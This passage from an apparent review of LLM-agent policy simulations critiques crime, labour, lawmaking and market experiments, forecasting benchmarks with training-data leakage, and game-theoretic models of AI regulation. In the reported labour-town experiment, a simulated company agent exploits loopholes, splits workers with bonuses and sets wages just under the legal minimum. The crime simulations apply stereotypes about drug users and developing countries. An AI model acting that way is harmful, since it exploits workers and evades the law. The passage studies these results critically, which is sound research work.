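| Assault, Country C | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.3624 |
| Assault, Country D | 0.0003 | 0.0217 | 0.4100 |

In the developed countries, both models' estimates for theft were close to the official rates, as were Qwen's for assault. LLaMA overestimated assault in all four countries, by a factor of 46 in Country A and by more than a thousand in Countries C and D. It also ranked the two developing countries as the most violent, although their official rates are the lowest. Qwen overestimated assault in Country D by a factor of about 70.

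The researchers emphasise that Qwen's errors in Countries A, B and C were at most about 0.002. But when the real rate is 0.0001, an error of that size would be 20 times the rate itself. A forecast of no crime at all would have been more accurate than Qwen on three of the four figures for Countries C and D. Qwen's exact match on assault in Country C depends on one violent agent out of 10,000.

Wang and colleagues attribute the excess in developing countries to crimes that the police never record. Underreporting is a real problem, but it can hardly explain why LLaMA's figure for Country B was also 42 times too high. The explanation also makes the test hard to fail, because a mismatch is blamed on the official statistics even though a match would count in the simulation's favour.

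A more basic problem is that the columns measure different things. The official figure counts recorded crimes per person, normally over a year, while the simulated figure is the share of agents who choose the crime when they face one tempting scene. To get from one to the other, a researcher would need

*R* = *n* × *p* × *q*

where *R* is the yearly recorded rate, *n* is the number of comparable temptations an average person meets in a year, *p* is the chance of giving in to one, and *q* is the share of such crimes that reach the records. The simulation estimates only *p*. With Qwen's *p* of 0.0116, ten temptations a year and one crime in five recorded, the yearly rate would be 0.0232, twice the simulated figure. The two rates should agree only if *n* × *q* happens to equal 1. Nobody has measured *n* for luxury handbags, and official theft figures also include bicycles and phones. A different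 handbag or a ruder stranger might have produced a different *p*, so even a close match may owe something to the wording of the scene.

In all four countries, agents whose personas mentioned using drugs committed every simulated theft and assault. About a quarter of the agents in Country A used drugs, but only a handful did in Country C, which largely explains why Country C had so little crime. The model seems to have applied a stereotype, as Peng and colleagues' digital twins did, and each country's crime rate largely depended on how many agents fitted it. A government that tested a drug-treatment programme on this simulated society would conclude that ending drug use eliminates theft. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may similarly exaggerate links between particular faiths and crime.

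They also varied the punishment that agents expected, from level 0 (no legal consequences) to level 5 (for theft, more than seven years in prison). Crime rose sharply at level 0 and fell as penalties grew. In Country A it disappeared at level 3, which for theft meant one or two years in prison and a large fine. The direction is plausible, but real people still steal and fight where the penalty is prison. The prompt stated the penalty just before the agent chose, whereas few people in a bar fight are reminded of the penalty, and the scale had no separate setting for the chance of being caught. When the prompt mentioned no penalty, Country A's crime rates were closest to those under fairly mild penalties, and the researchers take this as agreement with the country's actual law. But both sets of rates are simulated, so the comparison cannot show that real penalties deter real people to the same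 degree.

### A company, three workers and a legislature

The small experiments take place in an isolated town with one company and three workers. Each acts twice a month for four simulated months. The company's prompt gives it the sole goal of maximising its capital and permits illegal actions if the likely reward outweighs the risk. The workers try to maximise a welfare index that combines their hourly wage, working hours, cash and the company's spending on safety. They can work normally, negotiate, sue, strike or commit sabotage. The language model DeepSeek-Chat makes the decisions, and the researchers ran each version of the town six times.

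Welfare averaged 58.75 with no legal system and 67.52 when the town started without laws but had a legislature that could write them. Workers without a legal system did slightly better at first, because they protested immediately and won small concessions. Then the company began offering bonuses to individual workers. It tried to divide the workforce eight times across the six runs, and in seven of these cases fewer than two workers kept protesting. Where there was a legislature, the company moved to unregulated forms of exploitation each time a new law closed a loophole. It also tested the limits of the rules, in one version setting the wage at 29.5, just under the legal minimum of 30, and restoring the legal wage when workers sued.

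Wang and colleagues then changed the procedure. In the corrupt version, rulings and new laws that favoured the workers had a 70 per cent chance of being changed to favour the company. In the costly version, suing required paying a $200 fee and missing work. The table gives the average number of actions per run.

| | Lawsuits by workers | Lawsuits by company | Protest and sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
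| No starting laws | 7.0 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| No starting laws, corrupt | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Basic starting laws | 5.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Basic starting laws, costly lawsuits | 5.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

Under corruption, workers sued about half as often and the company about five times as often, which fits the researchers' conclusion that the company had turned the courts into a weapon. Protest and sabotage were no more common in the corrupt town than in the honest one, although the researchers write that exploited workers in the corrupt town resorted to them. When lawsuits were costly, workers sued slightly more often, although the researchers suggest that the cost deterred them. Protest almost vanished and normal work increased. Welfare was lower when lawsuits were costly, at 69.63 compared with 74.72. With six runs per version and standard deviations of roughly 7 to 12 points, both this gap and the gap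 between the lawless and law-making towns could be due to chance.

Some of the results follow from the set-up. The starting laws set minimums for wages and safety spending, and both are part of the index of workers' welfare, so a law that the company mostly obeyed would raise that index almost by definition. In another version, the researchers gave the workers the belief that the law cannot protect the weak and that companies always win, and the workers never sued. The legislature's instructions let it act only on problems that appear in the lawsuits, so when workers think suing is pointless, it has no evidence that anything is wrong. Real legislatures can also learn of problems from newspapers, unions and inspectors.

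### Lawmaking by vote

In the labour town, a single module writes the laws without a vote. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) studies how language models vote on laws they propose themselves. The simulation is named after Nomic, a game in which players change the rules as they play. It gives a group of models one of four dilemmas about governing AI: a self-driving car collision, algorithmic discrimination, the scanning of people's social connections, or a symphony composed by AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. The winner gets 10 points. If the vote is tied or undecided, agents get 5 points each.

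In the mixed groups, ten open-source models played together in 24 games, totaling 120 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds and Llama 2 won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each, and 30 rounds had no winner. Since Llama 2 did so much better than its successor, winning votes from other models is probably a poor sign of good lawmaking. Hota and Jokinen similarly warn that a high win rate does not ensure sound legal reasoning.

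The other groups each consisted of five copies of one model. In the mixed groups, agents voted for their own proposals in 3 to 44 per cent of rounds, depending on the model. In the uniform groups, the figure reached 87 per cent for Llama 2 and 74 per cent for Qwen 3. Agents in the uniform groups also returned a vote to someone who had just supported them 45 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent in the mixed groups. Hota and Jokinen conclude that using different models makes deliberation less insular.

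But the groups differed in size as well as diversity. An agent that votes at random picks itself one time in ten in a group of ten, and one time in five in a group of five. Size also fully explains the reported difference in the density of the voting network, which was 0.11 in mixed groups and 0.25 in uniform ones. If *n* agents cast one vote each, they create *n* links out of a possible *n*(*n* − 1), so the density is always 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.11 for ten agents and 0.25 for five, however they vote. Self-voting at 87 per cent is too high for size to explain, but the points system may have encouraged it. If five agents all vote for themselves, each gets 5 points, for a total of 25, whereas a round with a winner awards only 10 in total. The rules therefore reward deadlock, and five copies of one model can easily settle on the same strategy.

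A NomicLaw vote has no consequences beyond the points, because nobody has to live under the winning rule. The simulation has a text and a voting procedure, but no public whose incentives the text could change and no court to interpret it. Hota and Jokinen list the lack of amendments and appeals among its limits, and they have not yet checked whether the competing proposals differ in substance or only in wording.

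### The same traders under different rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) isolated the effect of the rules more cleanly by keeping everything else the same. His market has four buyers and four sellers, who can each trade one unit per period. The unit is worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers and costs the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best result is three trades with a total gain of 120 (70 + 45 + 5), since the fourth buyer values the unit at less than it costs the fourth seller. Each agent knows its own value or cost and the history of the market, but not the best result.

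Chupilkin gave these agents five sets of rules, which differ in who may act, in what order, and what the others can see. In a call market, everyone submits a secret price and a central rule matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and can accept a standing offer or post their own. Under posted offers, sellers name prices and buyers take one or pass. Under posted bids, buyers name prices and sellers take one or pass. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each pair trades if the buyer's single bid is at least as high as the seller's single ask. The table shows how much of the possible gain each set of rules produced, first averaged over four models and then separately for three of them.

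| | All models (%) | Trades per period | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 2.55 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 2.42 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Posted offers | 66.5 | 1.52 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | 66.2 | 1.41 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 1.91 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

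Changing only the rules moved the average by up to 32 percentage points. It also changed who benefited, with buyers receiving 83.7 per cent of the gains when sellers named the prices and 14.3 per cent when buyers did. The best model depended on the rules too. Gemini ranked first in call markets and last in continuous double auctions.

Part of this effect would occur with any traders. In bilateral bargaining, each buyer has a one-in-four chance of meeting each seller. Even if every pair that could gain from trading did so, the average total would be 101.25, or 84 per cent of the maximum, because random pairing sometimes matches the wrong buyers and sellers. The further fall to the observed 56 per cent depends on how the agents bid, which varied greatly between models. Gemini came close to the 84 per cent limit, while Claude Sonnet achieved less than half of it. There is no reason to assume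 that people would match the average of the four models.

The generosity of whichever side named the prices also comes from the agents' behaviour. The training that makes chatbots accommodating may contribute to it, though this experiment cannot show whether it does. Chupilkin warns against treating the results as stable facts about human markets, and cites Henning and colleagues, who found that language-model agents do not replicate human traders in experimental finance. Market simulations are easier to check than some others, because economists have been running laboratory markets with people since the 1960s. Wang and colleagues have no comparable measurements from real workplaces to check their labour town against.

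A simulated company can find weaknesses in a law even if it doesn't behave much like a real company. If a statute regulates wages but not safety spending, any employer could exploit the gap, and a lawyer can confirm it by reading the text. But a simulation can credibly predict how many employers would exploit it, and how quickly, only if its earlier predictions have matched the public record.

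## Testing policy simulations against what happened

People who say a policy simulation works may mean any of four things. A simulation is plausible if informed people find its agents' behaviour believable. It fits known data if its output matches the records its builders used to set it up. It has predictive validity if its output matches outcomes the builders did not use. It is useful if it helps an official prepare or decide better.

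None of these guarantees the next. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a simulation of Reddit in which agents followed the first like or dislike a comment received. This behaviour was plausible because people do it too, but the agents did it more than people do, so the simulation did not fit the data.

A simulation that fits past data well may still predict badly. Suppose a modeller has ten annual traffic counts and a simulation with ten adjustable settings. She can probably tune the settings until the simulation reproduces all ten counts, even if it is wrong about why people drive. The mistake can show up only when she compares the simulation's prediction for the eleventh year with the actual count.

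An accurate prediction can also be useless. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 of the 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015 have become law. A forecaster who always says "it won't pass" would so far have been right about 97 per cent of them, but could not tell a senator which clause to change. An exercise can also be useful without predicting anything, as a fire drill is.

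### Plausibility as the usual test

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact and stand in for people. In 15 of them, all the evidence of realism was subjective, and in another seven, the researchers relied mainly on subjective evidence. For subjective evidence, researchers usually had somebody rate how believable the agents were, or argued that the results resembled a familiar pattern such as conformity or an echo chamber. The raters were experts (often the researchers themselves), paid online workers or language models, which in the worst cases were judging their own believability.

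Such tests are easy to pass because people are poor at recognising AI-written text, especially when they have no human text to compare it with. When researchers compared the two kinds of text statistically, they found clear differences. The agents' texts were longer and more polite.

Twelve studies used human data as a main check, but even these often tested the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg judge models by their operational validity, which means being accurate enough for their intended purpose. Researchers usually simulate a social media platform to find out how a new feed algorithm would change users' behaviour. If they check only whether the simulated posts read like real ones, they learn little about when users reply to one another, which the algorithm would affect.

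The review also found that no study had varied its settings thoroughly enough to identify which ones produced the results. Most relied on a single run, although a language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. Older agent-based models had similar problems. Other researchers could rarely replicate them, and software bugs caused some of their findings. Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to make these problems worse, because nobody can trace why an agent gave a particular answer.

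They acknowledge that the field is young, and their search ended in March 2025. But *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) still says most such simulators are tested for surface plausibility or against controlled experiments, not against real-world outcomes.

### One forecast or many agents

Le and colleagues built GPS-Bench to test policy simulations against the public record. It contains 1,233 AI policy measures, such as bills, regulations and export controls. For 679 cases, human annotators used cited evidence to record whom the measure affected, what those parties did, and whether the measure helped or harmed them. A language model labelled another 4,235 records, which the researchers used mainly for training. Models could learn from measures dated before 2024 and were tested on measures from 2024 onwards.

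Le and colleagues compared several ways of using a language model to predict whether a measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor (such as insurers, chipmakers and regulators) it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each of them. In a joint forecast, the model considers the whole measure and all the actors at once. In others, a separate agent plays each actor, and the agents answer alone, revise once after seeing one another's answers, or exchange messages over several rounds.

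The researchers scored predictions of the direction of impact using macro-F1, which is the average of one score for identifying the actors who benefit and another for identifying those who are harmed. Missed cases and false alarms lower both scores. A perfect forecaster gets a macro-F1 of 1, and one that always gives the more common answer gets about 0.39.

The joint forecast scored 0.77. Separate agents scored 0.65, then 0.64 after one revision and 0.70 after three rounds of messages. That partial recovery may not be reliable. In another test, on 20 measures, agents that lobbied one another fell from 0.735 to 0.65, while agents that debated finished with the same score they started with.

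Le and colleagues argue that the joint forecast did better because the effects of a policy are relative. A rule that restricts online platforms may help consumers and regulators for the same reason that it harms the platforms, and an agent that considers only one party can miss this. But the joint prompt asked for a neutral policy analyst's view, whereas the separate prompts told each agent to reason only from its own interests, so some of the gap may come from the role-play rather than from splitting up the task.

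The score of 0.77 also depends on someone having already listed the affected actors. When GPT-3.5 had to identify them, its F1 score, counting only the affected actors, was 0.39 with a joint forecast and 0.25 with separate agents. A typical measure affects about five of the 34 actors, but self-interested agents claimed to be affected far more often. Predicting what actors would do was harder still. Given 15 possible actions, such as lobbying, suing or complying, the best model scored 0.25, compared with 0.12 for always answering "comply".

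Examples of past cases helped the simulations more than descriptions of the actors' character. Detailed personas describing each actor's wants and fears raised the scores of separate agents based on GPT-3.5 and Qwen but cut DeepSeek's from 0.61 to 0.45. With examples of how comparable actors had fared under earlier measures, all three scored at least 0.70. Further training on such records raised a small Qwen model's score from 0.604 to 0.716. A version of that model reached 0.85 on a different test set, but a language model had written some of the labels in both the test and training data, so part of that gain may come from learning to reproduce that language model's labelling.

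Separate agents produce an account of how events might unfold, which a joint forecast lacks. That account can include the right participants but get the relationship between them wrong. In a simulation of a US programme that gives researchers computing power, the agents for NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed working with the other. Both companies did contribute, committing $30 million and $20 million respectively, but they were among six firms that made parallel commitments to the government and were not partners in a deal with each other.

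### Which bills pass

Le and colleagues scored predictions of whether a measure would pass by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of adopted measures that the forecaster predicted would pass and the share of failed measures that it predicted would fail. A forecaster that always predicts failure scores only 0.5, no matter how rarely measures pass.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
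| Jurisdiction only | 0.86 |
| The bill alone | 0.80 |
| The bill and earlier events | 0.89 |
| The bill and a multi-agent simulation | 0.96 (contaminated) |

A measure's jurisdiction alone gave a better forecast than the bill itself, largely because the failures in the collection are concentrated in certain jurisdictions, especially the US Congress. Adding the events that led up to a bill raised the forecast's score by 0.09 to 0.89, only 0.03 above the jurisdiction rule. Reporting the 0.89 without that comparison would make the simulation look much better at forecasting than it is. Adding the same events made impact forecasts worse. On the 17 measures with such a history, the joint forecasts of all three models scored between 0.05 and 0.07 lower.

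### When the model may already know the answer

A language model can appear to predict a past vote if its training text reported the result. Researchers call this training-data leakage. When it happens, the test may measure what the model remembers rather than how well it forecasts. Leakage is especially likely for well-documented policies, which are also the easiest to score.

To avoid testing a model on outcomes it had seen in training, Le and colleagues used an old version of GPT-3.5 as their main forecaster. Its training text ends in September 2021, more than two years before the first test cases. Even so, when they tested it for knowledge of six facts about outcomes from 2023 or later, it produced four. Some of the outcomes may have been easy to guess, or some later text may have got into the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, produced all six. A small Qwen model produced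 only one but still reproduced later events at a high rate in another test, so a low score on such tests doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the outcomes.

The prompt can also reveal the outcome. The researchers removed words such as "enacted" and "vetoed" from the bill summaries, but they write that the summaries leak the outcome for most US bills. Given only the titles of 329 US bills, models had a balanced accuracy of 0.51 to 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Titles also contain less legitimate information than summaries, so leakage may not explain all of the difference in accuracy. The researchers label the multi-agent score of 0.96 as contaminated and keep it only as an upper bound.

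Using newer bills would solve the problem, but too few of them have failed so far. A bill's adoption is known at once, while its failure may not be certain until the legislature adjourns, up to two years later. Le and colleagues found 87 bills from after January 2025, when one model's knowledge ends, but only 19 had both a final outcome and a verified history, and only one of those had failed. They have therefore stored 68 dated predictions about pending measures and will score them after the current Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

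Using an old model makes the test cleaner but less relevant to current systems, since the comparison of joint and separate forecasts includes no model released in 2026. The joint forecast's advantage may be smaller with stronger models. In an earlier, smaller version of the test, it beat separate agents by 0.20 with GPT-3.5 but by only 0.09 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may be better at simulating individual actors, but Claude's training data may also have included what happened to them.

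### The Lucas critique

Even a simulation that predicted past policies without any leakage could fail on a new one. The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic reason in 1976. *ADAGE* (2025), which presents a framework for simulations with adaptive agents, paraphrases his critique as an argument with two premises:

1. An economic model is made up of rules describing the decisions that are best for people in their circumstances.
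2. Those decisions change systematically when the circumstances change.

A change in policy changes which model correctly describes people's behaviour, so a model fitted to behaviour under the old policy can give wrong predictions about the new one.

Suppose a repair firm's van enters a toll zone 250 days a year, and garaging it inside the zone would cost an extra $3,000 a year. At a toll of $9, the firm pays $2,250 a year and keeps driving in. At $15 it would pay $3,750, so it rents the garage. Records from years when the toll was between $5 and $9 would show no such firm renting a garage, and a model fitted to those records would predict that none will at $15. A model that included the cost of the garage would correctly predict the change. The critique therefore applies much more to models that treat past behaviour as fixed than to models of the reasons behind it.

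Language-model agents seem exposed to the critique because all the text they learn from was written under earlier policies. A later version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) describes human behaviour entering a model through social science writing, which states theories and findings, and through ordinary text, such as news and online posts, which shows people making decisions. If few people have ever rented a garage to avoid a toll, an agent may not generate that option. Training on actors' records, which raised the scores in GPS-Bench, may increase the risk because it ties a model more closely to what those actors did under earlier measures.

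How much this matters depends on how different the new policy is. New York's transport models forecast total traffic fairly accurately under a toll that the city had never charged, presumably because drivers' trade-offs between time and money had not changed much.

The main reply is that an agent able to reason about incentives can adapt to new ones. If the prompt mentions the toll and the price of the garage, a language model can do the arithmetic. Manning and Horton's agents predicted first moves in newly generated games, which supports this reply within one family of games.

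*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* reports a simulation of a minimum wage. Language models played employers who had to hire one of two dishwashers, one with a year's experience and one with none. The inexperienced applicant asked for $13 an hour and the experienced one for between $12 and $17. A minimum wage of $15 raised any lower request to $15, so the inexperienced applicant was often no longer cheaper. Across 43 models, the minimum wage raised the average experience of the person hired by about one month, or by three months if the prompt also said that $12 was the typical wage. An earlier experiment with real employers in an online labour market had found a similar shift towards more productive workers.

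The result was in the right direction, but its size depended heavily on one sentence in the prompt. The simulated employers also had to hire someone, so the test could not show whether a minimum wage reduces hiring. Economists had already written about this kind of shift, so the models may have drawn on discussions of minimum wages in their training text.

Other simulations use agents that learn by trial and error, and some of their designers make stronger claims. *The AI Economist* (2021) states that its framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its simulated workers adapt as the tax policy changes. *LLM Economist* (2025) lets agents vote periodically on who sets the taxes and claims that this mitigates the critique. *ADAGE* claims only that adaptive behaviour helps.

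Adaptive agents don't just repeat past behaviour, but the modeller has to assume that they adapt as people would. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that language-model agents are less averse to losses than people and discount future rewards more heavily. Both traits affect how someone responds to a new tax or fine.

Sometimes the modeller tells the agents to adapt. To simulate people growing tired of pandemic restrictions, *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) told its agents that the epidemic had lasted 30 weeks longer than it actually had. The simulated outbreak could then become more severe even though the virus had not changed. This is a reasonable way to explore the effects fatigue might have, but it provides no evidence of how tired real people would be after another 30 weeks.

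### Forecasts that change the outcome

People may also react to the forecast itself. Suppose that drivers expect 800 cars on a road on a holiday morning, and that 1,000 will come if nobody publishes a forecast. Suppose also that, for every two cars by which a published forecast exceeds 800, one driver stays at home. If *f* is the forecast and *y* the number of cars that come, then

*y* = 1,000 − 0.5(*f* − 800)

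If the authority publishes its honest forecast of 1,000, only 900 cars arrive. If it corrects the forecast to 900, then 950 arrive. The only forecast that comes true is about 933, where *f* and *y* are equal. To find it, a simulation must include people's response to its own output. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, as when a predicted fuel shortage causes a real one because drivers rush to fill their tanks.

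Larooij and Törnberg point out that people, unlike birds in a flock, notice and name the social patterns they create, and that these named patterns then influence what people do.

Officials react to forecasts too, which makes it harder to compare forecasts with what happened. New York's authorities, for example, tolled the FDR Drive detour because modellers had predicted that drivers would use it. If few drivers now take that detour, the forecast may look wrong because the authorities acted on it. A fair test would have to estimate what drivers would have done if the authorities had ignored the forecast.

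### Rehearsals, stress tests and public models

Simulations can help officials without forecasting anything. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked for about 16 months with a university's emergency preparedness team. The team usually revised the previous year's plans using its members' experience. It knew about agent-based models but had never used them because it doubted they could capture enough detail of a real situation.

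The team chose the graduation ceremony, which brings together thousands of students, relatives and staff. Traditional evacuation models treat a crowd mainly as a physical flow through exits. The team also had to consider how to word announcements, where to put volunteers and whom people would trust. Over five rounds of design, the researchers developed a simulation with 13,000 language-model agents who moved and communicated during various emergencies. The simulation influenced volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, although the team had not committed to using the results.

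Li and colleagues recommend starting with situations in which officials can check the simulation against reality, because the team engaged seriously only once it could do so. Early versions were useful even when they were wrong, because they prompted team members to explain things about roles and relationships that nobody had written down. The researchers also recommend developing the simulation and the policy together, since each changes what people need from the other. They studied one team and showed that it used the simulation, but not that an evacuation would now be safer.

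A simulation can be useful as a rehearsal even if its numbers are inaccurate. If a simulated rumour sends a crowd to a blocked exit, planners can check whether they have a response without knowing how likely the rumour is. But a rehearsal that reveals no problems is weak evidence of safety, because simulated people tend to be too similar to one another and the unusual behaviour that causes trouble may never appear.

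Officials can also stress-test a law by asking a language model how it might fail. In work that preceded GPS-Bench, Le and colleagues gave a model neutral descriptions of 11 governance failures, including the Fukushima nuclear accident and the British Post Office's Horizon scandal. They asked it which safeguard had failed, such as enforcement or independent verification. The model agreed with the official inquiry in eight of the 11 cases. The researchers' own coding, available for only eight cases, agreed in four. Leakage is a concern here too, because the cases are famous and the inquiry reports are public. Still, officials can check a suggested weakness against the proposed rule, just as they can check a loophole found by a simulated company.

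In *Knowledge Twins*, Mulgan (2026) argues that every law or spending programme rests on a model of what causes what, even if nobody has written it down, and that each ministry or agency should therefore maintain a "knowledge twin", a public account of what it believes its actions will cause. The twin would represent a body of knowledge, rather than a person as some digital twins do. It would combine research, current data and practitioners' experience, and language models would do much of the synthesis. Mulgan's precedent is economic policy, where governments already publish forecasts and independent bodies such as Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies examine the assumptions behind them.

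This proposal has not been tested, and a fluent summary by a language model could make weak evidence look conclusive. Publishing the model would also help people get around a rule by showing them which responses the ministry had not anticipated. But outsiders can test a forecast only if they can see it, as they could with the forecast for New York's toll.

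## Games between regulators, companies and the public

It can be hard to work out why a rule failed in a simulation with thousands of agents. Game theorists use models with far fewer parts, so they can trace each result to an assumption. They turn a governance question into a game by specifying the players, the moves open to each, what each player knows when it moves, and the payoffs, which are numbers that represent how good each outcome is for each player.

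Suppose a rule requires AI companies to test a product for safety before selling it. The players are a company, which can comply or skip the tests, and a regulator, which can inspect or not. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice.

### The inspection game

Suppose skipping the tests saves the company 2 and an inspected violator pays a fine of 10. An inspection costs the regulator 1, and catching a violator is worth 4 to it, perhaps in reputation or future budget. The table lists the company's payoff first.

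| | Regulator inspects | Regulator stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Company violates | −8, 3 | 2, 0 |
| Company complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

For every combination of actions, either the regulator or the company would do better by switching. If the company violates the rules, the regulator wants to inspect. If the regulator inspects, the company wants to comply. But inspecting a compliant company wastes money, so the regulator wants to stop, and without inspections the company wants to violate again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

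Let *q* be the probability of an inspection. Violating earns the company 2 − 10*q* on average and complying earns it 0, so the company is indifferent when *q* = 0.2. Now let *p* be the probability of a violation. Inspecting earns the regulator 4*p* − 1 on average and not inspecting earns it 0, so the regulator is indifferent when *p* = 0.25. In equilibrium, the regulator inspects one time in five and the company violates one time in four.

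If the government doubles the fine to 20, the company is indifferent when 2 − 20*q* = 0, so the inspection rate *q* falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The fine does not appear in the regulator's condition, 4*p* − 1 = 0, so the violation rate *p* stays at 0.25. To reduce violations, the government would have to change the regulator's payoffs. If catching a violator were worth 8 to the regulator, or an inspection cost only 0.5, the violation rate would fall to 0.125.

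The share of companies caught is *p* × *q*, which falls from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent when the fine doubles. A minister who saw only the number of convictions would wrongly conclude that the higher fine had halved the number of offences.

### Do higher fines deter?

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, modeled drivers and traffic police as players in a game and found that higher penalties reduce policing but leave crime unchanged. He extended this result to regulated industries. He was arguing against the economic theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the penalty against a fixed chance of getting caught. He called treating that chance as fixed the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island. Rain is equally likely whether or not people carry umbrellas, but police patrol less when drivers stop speeding. He concluded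 that rewarding people for obeying the law would also reduce policing and leave crime unchanged.

His main empirical support was a 1978 review that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter. This is weak support, because poor data would also produce unclear results.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that Tsebelis's result, that larger fines do not reduce violations, fails if the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis had claimed that it holds even then, because police who patrolled more than the equilibrium rate would find nobody speeding and would cut back. This assumes that the police are free to cut back. Suppose instead that a statute obliges a regulator to inspect 15 per cent of companies every year, and that a company gains 2 from a violation. With a fine of 10, a violation earns 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 on average,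 so companies violate. With a fine of 20, it loses them 1 on average, so they comply. The effect of a larger fine therefore depends on whether the regulator can bind itself to an inspection rate.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also showed that, when both players move at once, the result holds only if the players have a limited set of options, such as inspecting or not, and the change in payoffs is small enough. In the game above, for instance, cutting the fine below 2 would make violation worthwhile even for a company that knew it would be inspected.

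In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argued that Tsebelis's game should include repeated encounters and Ordeshook that it should include more than two players, while Tsebelis defended his original analysis. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt the game using findings mainly from British studies and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, though less reliably than incentives for people who obey the law.

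Laboratory experiments suggest that Tsebelis was right that higher penalties reduce inspections but wrong that they leave crime unchanged. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds as either potential thieves or inspectors. A theft gained 5 points, and the penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Under his theory, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83 per cent to 20 per cent and left theft at 50 per cent. Both fell, and the effect on theft was stronger.

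Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, ran the complementary test with 200 people. Paying inspectors more for catching thieves reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but it also increased inspections, which in theory should not change. People evidently respond to both their own incentives and their opponent's. Tsebelis could reply that his result concerns the long run. He accepted that a higher penalty might reduce offences at first, and each penalty lasted only 15 rounds.

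### Populations that copy success

Few companies calculate mixed equilibria. Evolutionary game theory replaces calculation with imitation, so that strategies spread through a population when they earn more than the alternatives. With two strategies, the standard description is the replicator equation,

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*₁ − *f*₂)

where *x* is the share of the population using the first strategy, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the average payoffs of the two. The left-hand side is the speed at which *x* changes. The share grows when the first strategy earns more and shrinks when it earns less. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is largest when the population is evenly divided and zero when everyone does the same thing, because then there is nobody different to copy.

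In a version of the inspection game with many companies, many inspectors and the original fine of 10, half the companies start out violating and a tenth of the inspectors start out inspecting. Violating has a payoff 1 higher than complying, and inspecting has a payoff 1 higher than staying away, so both become more common. Once more than a fifth of inspectors inspect, violation declines. Once fewer than a quarter of companies violate, inspection declines too, and eventually violation becomes profitable again. Under this equation, the shares of companies violating and inspectors inspecting circle around 0.25 and 0.2 without settling there, although their averages over a full cycle equal those values. If real industries behaved like this, evaluators who studied a single year might catch a peak or a trough and credit the wrong policy.

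### Developers, regulators and users

Several groups have used this method to study AI regulation. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), for example, applies it to AI companies, users and government regulators. The three-population model in *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly what makes trust and compliance last. In this model, users either trust and adopt an AI system or avoid it, developers either comply with safety rules or don't, and regulators either enforce the rules or save money by not enforcing them.

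Let *x* be the share of users who trust, *y* the share of developers who comply and *z* the share of regulators who enforce. In the basic version, the advantage of each of these strategies over its alternative is:

- trusting: *b*(*y* + *e*(1 − *y*))
- complying: *uxz* − *c*
- enforcing: −*k* − *vx*(1 − *y*)

Here *b* is the benefit of a safe system, and *e* is the fraction of that benefit that an unsafe system provides, so *e* is negative if the unsafe system does harm. A developer's payoff falls by *c* if it complies and by *u* if a regulator punishes it. A regulator's payoff falls by *k* if it enforces the rules and by a further *v* if it punishes a violator.

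The advantage of enforcing is always negative, because regulators get funded whenever people adopt AI, even if the regulators enforce nothing. Enforcement therefore dies out and *z* falls to zero. The advantage of complying is then −*c*, so compliance also dies out, however severe the official penalty. Users then have only unsafe systems, which they keep using if *e* is positive and abandon if it is negative.

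One remedy is for the government to pay regulators a reward *R* for each violator they catch. The advantage of enforcing becomes −*k* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*R* − *v*). But if every developer complied, regulators would have nobody to catch, and enforcement would again cost money and earn nothing. The reward in effect recreates the inspection game. If all users trust, *k* and *v* are both 0.5, and *R* is 2.5, enforcing breaks even when a quarter of developers are unsafe. Users will accept this risk as long as the harm from an unsafe system is less than three times the benefit from a safe one.

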